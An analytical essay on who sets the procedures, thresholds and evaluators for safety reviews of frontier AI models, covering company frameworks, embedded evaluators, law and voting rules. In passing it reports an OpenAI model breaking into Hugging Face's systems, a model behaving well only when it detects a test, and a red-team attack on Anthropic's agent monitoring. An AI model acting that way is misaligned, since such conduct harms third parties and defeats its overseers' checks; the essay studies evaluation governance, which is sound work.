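Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) around Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could become severely dangerous. On 17 April, Google added lower thresholds for earlier review, called Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes these as triggering a proportionate assessment when a risk has become significant but isn't yet critical.

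The two levels form a threshold agenda, so majority votes on them can't conflict, but whoever sets the levels still decides when each kind of review begins. The lower level limits the damage if Google has set the higher one too high.

Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include an explicit decision about whether a risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal governance body must approve a safety case before Google can deploy a model broadly. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

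If that summary is accurate, Google's reviewers can block a model's release by withholding approval, which OpenAI's advisers cannot do. But the reviewers work for Google, and somebody has to decide when a limited release becomes a broad one.

### How much outside evaluators can do

An outside evaluator can add a judgement that the company doesn't control, but the company usually decides when to ask for it. OpenAI promises to work with third parties to test a model's capabilities if it thinks a release warrants such testing and if suitable testing is "available and feasible". Its advisory group may also ask independent experts for opinions. OpenAI's framework for legal compliance likewise permits the company to seek outside advice but doesn't require it.

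Anthropic sets more detailed terms for its outside reviewers. They must know how to test for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The organisation's success shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with it. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them.

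Under these rules, Anthropic can withhold information from reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, so they see almost everything. They can publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them, but they can't disclose confidential information or vote on the decision.

The order of events further limits the influence of outside reviewers. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, which normally happens after the executives have approved it. It asks for public comments within 30 days, so a critical review may appear when the model is already in use. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and may require this later.

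Anthropic can also split a report among several reviewers according to their expertise, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This is sensible when a report covers both biology and computer security, but it resembles assigning separate questions to evaluators 2 and 3 in the release example. Each specialist might find their own section convincing while nobody outside the company judges whether the sections together justify the conclusion. Giving one reviewer the whole report would avoid that problem.

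METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has also influenced the procedures for evaluating them. OpenAI credits it with first proposing responsible scaling policies, in which developers set out thresholds and safeguards. The government evaluators in the UK and US, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began by testing models under agreements with developers, without a legal power to demand access. An evaluator in that position can choose its own tests but depends on the developer for access to the model.

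In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could see how a model develops instead of receiving a finished report. Their power will depend on who selects them, what they may examine, and whether they can publish a finding that the company disputes.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It observed that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. A law that relies on a company's framework can turn voluntary promises into duties, but the company still wrote them.

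California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The earlier *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of OpenAI's own approach and goes beyond the legal requirements in places. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal compliance, so a reader can't assume that every promise in its main policy is legally binding.

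OpenAI's compliance framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI must reduce it before deploying the model. This rule is firmer than a promise to seek advice, but OpenAI still decides what level is acceptable and whether a model exceeds it.

The framework also gives some power to people outside the main chain of command. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, and the company must review the framework at least once a year. OpenAI must also consider every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models, but it doesn't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. If that release is delayed, the old report could stay in place longer than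 intended.

The EU AI Act gives public officials more power over the procedure. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the company's information isn't enough to show whether it is complying with the law, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts, demand access to the model, and fine a company that refuses access. Officials choose the questions and the evaluators in these evaluations. But they don't have to evaluate any model, and a company doesn't need their approval before releasing one.

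In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor's influence also depends on what it is asked to check. Anthropic already promises a third-party review about once a year, but this checks only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether it made the right decisions. A company could pass such an audit by following a procedure that always favours release.

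### Who can change the rules

Control over a procedure includes the power to replace it. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic's executives can usually approve a risk report without the board's approval, but they need it to change the rules.

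The companies also differ in when they tell the public about changes. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect. It revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. OpenAI promises to publish important changes to its legal compliance framework, and the reasons for them, within 30 days of making them, so a new rule could apply to a decision before outsiders know about it.

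Rule changes are hardest to judge when a difficult case is already under way. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after finding that Astra might be at that level, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another of its models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so OpenAI had good reason to revise its safety rules. But anyone revising rules at such a time already knows something about the case the rules will govern. The timing alone doesn't show whether OpenAI made the rules stricter or looser for Astra.

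The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI also recommended stricter practices for training: automatic pauses, tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and limits that would block training if a model too often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI hasn't yet made these practices firm rules, but said it was working on a framework to codify them. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star". The recommendations cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and don't apply to decisions about release.

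In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The new approach lets staff respond to what they learn about a model, but it also lets them choose evidence after seeing some of the results.

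## Who should set the procedures for AI evaluations

Developers choose most of the questions, evaluators and thresholds in reviews of their own models. In 2026 some developers began to let outside evaluators work in their offices, and the dispute shifted to who decides what these evaluators examine, who pays them and what they may publish. Serious advocates argue for giving control of the procedure to developers, independent evaluators, public authorities or the affected public, while others argue that no single party should control all of it.

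### The case for the developer

A company's staff know how they trained a model, how to draw out its abilities and where its safeguards are weak. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes an arrangement in which leading developers rely on this knowledge. Internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and outsiders confirm or supplement their work "where appropriate".

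Secrecy is a further reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so the company can't publish everything and let outsiders judge. Reviews also take time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers start hosting outside evaluators now, but accepts that this may slow or displace other work. Much of that burden falls on the developer, and an outsider who bears none of it has little reason to stop asking for tests.

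But the developer also wants a particular verdict. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results.

Anthropic's answer is to let outsiders see nearly what its own staff see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees now work inside the company, which has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. That is a good argument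 for inside access, but a poor one for letting the developer choose the evaluators, since the regulator sends the examiners. (Anthropic concedes that the parallel isn't perfect.)

OpenAI keeps more control. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but others reached similar conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed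 the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the promise.

In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI defends itself by saying that assessors get access "based on what each evaluation needs", including source code, training data and conversations with researchers. But it acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed.

The power to approve evaluators can by itself change the outcome. Suppose the release panel votes on r, and the developer can reject one member. If the developer rejects evaluator 2 and the replacement agrees with evaluator 1, the panel votes two to one to release the model.

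### The case for independent evaluators

Evaluators who can only answer a company's questions will miss whatever the company didn't think to ask about. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want auditors to define the metrics and criteria themselves, and to adjust the scope of an audit as issues emerge. A small pilot in March 2026 supports this approach. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

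Evaluators have also published the terms they want. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as senior employees, and protection from retaliation when their reasonable methods produce unflattering results. It also calls for no payment to depend on the findings.

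The position is weakest on payment. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get a top rating from one credit agency could try another. Shopping around for evaluators in this way has the same effect as Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which one approval is enough, so it lets more bad AI models through.

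Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes, although the open letter says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

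Even evaluators with no financial tie to the company may think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and company staff share social circles and ideas about risk, and could form a "monoculture". Their agreement would then be weak evidence, for the same reason that nine AI judges can be worth about two independent votes.

As a remedy, the signatories propose that each company host several organisations with different views and let them report where they disagree. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests paying for assessments from a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would launch. This would weaken the financial tie between a company and its evaluator, but the forum represents the companies. Kalkar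 and colleagues would keep companies and evaluators out of the fund's management.

Many advocates of independent evaluation are evaluators themselves, and would gain work and influence from it. Chowdhury, for example, is one of Kalkar's co-authors. An evaluator who chooses the questions also has agenda control. If that evaluator wants the release panel to withhold the model, they only have to ask about r.

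### The case for a public authority

Legislators can question a public authority, courts can review its decisions, and voters can replace the government behind it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which compares nine oversight systems in high-risk industries, adds practical reasons for public involvement. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the model evaluations that matter most for safety, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, because the information is sensitive and companies' claims are expensive to check. Private auditors under public oversight could do the rest more efficiently, including governance reviews and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

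Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, capacity and agility. Kalkar and colleagues also mention changes of political direction, funding restrictions and salary caps that make it hard to hire specialists. A government can also be biased towards a verdict, and its bias is less predictable than a developer's because it may change at an election.

However, a public authority can have power over the tests without running them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They model it on the board that a 2002 accounting law created to oversee the auditors of US public companies.

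Some legislatures have begun to regulate independent evaluation. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California's new law lets the state certify evaluators but doesn't require any company to use one. The network of nine countries and the European Union that issued NAAIMES (2026) is also developing shared practices for third-party evaluators.

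### The case for the affected public

Somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable, and testers have no special authority on that question. In the release example, an expert can measure the model's scores, but where to set the danger level depends partly on what people are willing to risk.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues for shifting control of AI from a small group of developers to a representative public. It cites Weval, a platform where communities write their own criteria for evaluating models. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats such control as a problem of social choice, and examines who takes part at which stage and how their input affects the outcome. Both works concern AI development in general, and their argument applies more easily to deciding what risk is acceptable than to designing tests.

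Someone has to design a public process too. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that a process can be "democratic in name only", depending on how it turns people's input into rules. Suppose a citizens' assembly has to choose the highest acceptable risk of a serious accident, and the organisers offer only two options, 5 percent and 10 percent. Citizens who would accept no more than 1 percent can't choose that limit, however carefully they deliberate.

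The public may not want to set the procedures either. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey from Fathom, an advocacy group that supports independent verification, in which 56 percent of Americans would trust independent experts to develop safety rules for AI. Citizens could still set the acceptable level of risk and leave the tests to experts, provided the citizens could add options to the organisers' list.

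### Dividing the levers

Kalkar and colleagues would give each part of the procedure to a different body. Legislators would decide which systems need a review, and standards bodies would decide what evaluators test against. A third body would license evaluators and check their work. A separately managed fund would collect fees from companies, then select and pay the evaluators. The evaluators' findings would count as evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide how to act on them. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose a more favourable one.

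Most of these bodies don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. Setting them up would cost money, and every handover between them could cause delay.

Dividing control over the procedure doesn't necessarily make the result neutral, for example when the developer chooses the release panel's questions and a public authority chooses how many votes a claim needs.

| | Two votes carry a claim | A claim needs all three votes |
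|---|---|---|
| Developer asks about p and q | release | withhold |
| Developer asks about r | withhold | withhold |

When the model is withheld by default, either party can prevent its release, but releasing it takes both. Now suppose the model is released unless the panel finds a reason to stop it. Only evaluator 3 thinks p is false and only evaluator 2 thinks q is false, so a vote on the reasons can't stop the release under either quota. A direct vote to block the release succeeds if two votes are enough, but not if all three are required. Either party can therefore ensure that the model is released, and both are needed to withhold it. Dividing power between the parties favours the default verdict, and neither party controls the default.

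### Whether the setter has a stake in the verdict

Critics of developer control assume that people with a stake in the result will use procedure to their advantage. Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In Fischbacher and Schudy's committees, chairs usually put their own proposal first, which helped it pass. But those chairs were trying to earn points, while staff who review a model may also care about being right.

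Even a designer with no stake in the verdict affects it by choosing the procedure, but a designer with a stake can choose the procedure that favours them every time. For example, a developer who always asks evaluators to vote on the reasons will get some releases approved that would otherwise have been rejected, without losing any.

A designer with no stake is hard to find, so it may be easier to take some choices away from everyone. Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotating assignments among qualified evaluators, or having them compete on the quality of their plans. Drawing lots would go further. Suppose one member of the release panel decides p and another decides q. Three of the six possible assignments lead to release, so a designer who picks the assignment can get either verdict, while a random draw gives each verdict an even chance.

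Assigning questions by random draw prevents manipulation, but it makes the verdict depend on chance when two of the three evaluators oppose release. It may also give a question to someone who knows little about it. Limiting the draw to specialists avoids this, but if only one evaluator is qualified to judge p, the draw has only one possible result.

### Whether the setter sees the judgements first

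Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing begins. The plan would state the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. Evaluators would have to document and justify any later change, and their report would have to separate the planned tests from exploratory work.

How much this protects the release panel depends on what the designer controls. The table gives the number of profiles, out of 64, in which a designer who wants the model released can get that outcome.

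| What the designer chooses | Fixed in advance | Chosen after seeing the answers |
|---|---|---|
| A vote on the reasons or a vote on r | 16 | 16 |
| Which evaluator decides p and which other evaluator decides q | 16 | 46 |

Fixing the assignment in advance removes most of the designer's power over it, but fixing the kind of vote in advance removes none, because a vote on the reasons suits the designer best whatever the evaluators answer. Fixing the order in advance also leaves the designer's power intact. If earlier answers bind later ones and the developer fixes the order as p, q, r, that order favours release even though nobody can change it once the answers are in. For choices like these, who fixes the procedure matters more than when they fix it.

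A fixed plan is also in tension with the reasons for putting evaluators inside companies. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously so evaluators can follow up unexpected findings. These evaluators will choose many of their questions after seeing earlier answers. Ali and colleagues showed how much a committee chair can gain from responding to each vote, though their chair knew everyone's preferences, and a team looking for security flaws has no such knowledge.

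A panel should consider a serious flaw even if nobody had planned to look for it. One compromise is to let an unplanned finding reopen a review but keep the original quota and default when the panel votes again. Evaluators could then pursue what they discover without changing how the panel counts their votes.

### How much inside knowledge good questions need

Outside evaluators with little access have struggled. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, they had six days on site. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues more generally that the access evaluators receive shapes their entire method.

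The right to choose an evaluation's questions is worth less without the means to run the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. In one joint exercise, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running any models.

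Twelve projects are a small sample, and Adan and colleagues could study only projects with enough public documentation. The projects focused on African languages, institutions and users, so they are indirect evidence about tests for dangerous abilities at a leading developer. The joint exercises are a closer comparison, because public bodies took part as members of the same network but still had unequal control.

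Some procedural choices require much more inside knowledge than others. Judging claim p, that the tests drew out the model's full ability, requires knowing a great deal about the model. But an outsider can decide whether a claim needs two votes or three, or what happens after a tie, without knowing anything about the training data. The developer's strongest argument therefore justifies giving it a say over the tests, but does little to justify giving it control over the quota, the default or the choice of evaluators.

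A developer can also exploit its knowledge by withholding some of it. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that they have too little evidence for a finding. How well this works depends on what happens by default when evaluators make such a report. Suppose the developer withholds the records that led evaluator 3 to reject p, so evaluator 3 abstains when the panel votes on r. Evaluators 1 and 2 then split one to one. If a tie blocks the model's release, the developer gains nothing by hiding the records, but if a tie allows the release, the developer gets what it wants.

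### Whether fixed rules can keep pace

Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite. At that rate, an annual audit would happen once every six releases. A bill before the US Congress would require reviews every six months, or once every three releases. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want those conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

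Anthropic's decision to stop relying on tests specified in advance supports the developers here, but it is a better argument for flexible tests than for flexible voting rules. A test for one kind of cyberattack may be useless a year later, while a rule that two of three evaluators must approve a release works equally well for the next model.

The choice between voting on reasons and voting on the verdict falls somewhere between these. Suppose evaluators discover that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. If the panel votes on the verdict, r, each evaluator can take the discovery into account immediately. If the panel votes on the reasons, p and q, someone must first add a third claim to the list, and whoever controls the list can delay it. Voting on the verdict therefore lets the panel handle new risks better, but gives less information about why a model failed.

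Agreeing on the voting rules beforehand may still be difficult. People can be more willing to accept a fair rule when they don't know which side they will be on, but a developer already knows that it will usually want to release its own model.

### Publishing the result under several procedures

A panel could also report the decision each of several procedures would have produced. The evaluators' open letter contains a similar proposal, which would let evaluators say how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company staff's.

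If a report on the release panel gave both the vote on the reasons and the vote on r, the two verdicts would match in 58 of the 64 profiles, and readers would know that the choice of procedure hadn't mattered. In the other six, readers would see the conflict, but the report wouldn't settle it. Requiring a release to pass both votes always gives the same result as the vote on r, because every profile that passes the vote on r also passes the vote on the reasons. Requiring it to pass at least one gives the same result as the vote on the reasons.

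Whoever chooses which procedures to report also has power over the verdict. If the designer adds the veto rule and requires every procedure to agree, the panel can release the model only when all three evaluators favour it.

Publishing every evaluator's answer to each question would let outsiders try any procedure on them. It would also reveal more confidential information, and evaluators might hesitate to record an unpopular judgement, as members of drug committees may when the FDA publishes their votes. Replacing names with anonymous labels would reduce that hesitation and still allow a recount, which only requires knowing which answers came from the same person. On a panel of three, though, people who know the evaluators could probably guess who gave which answers.
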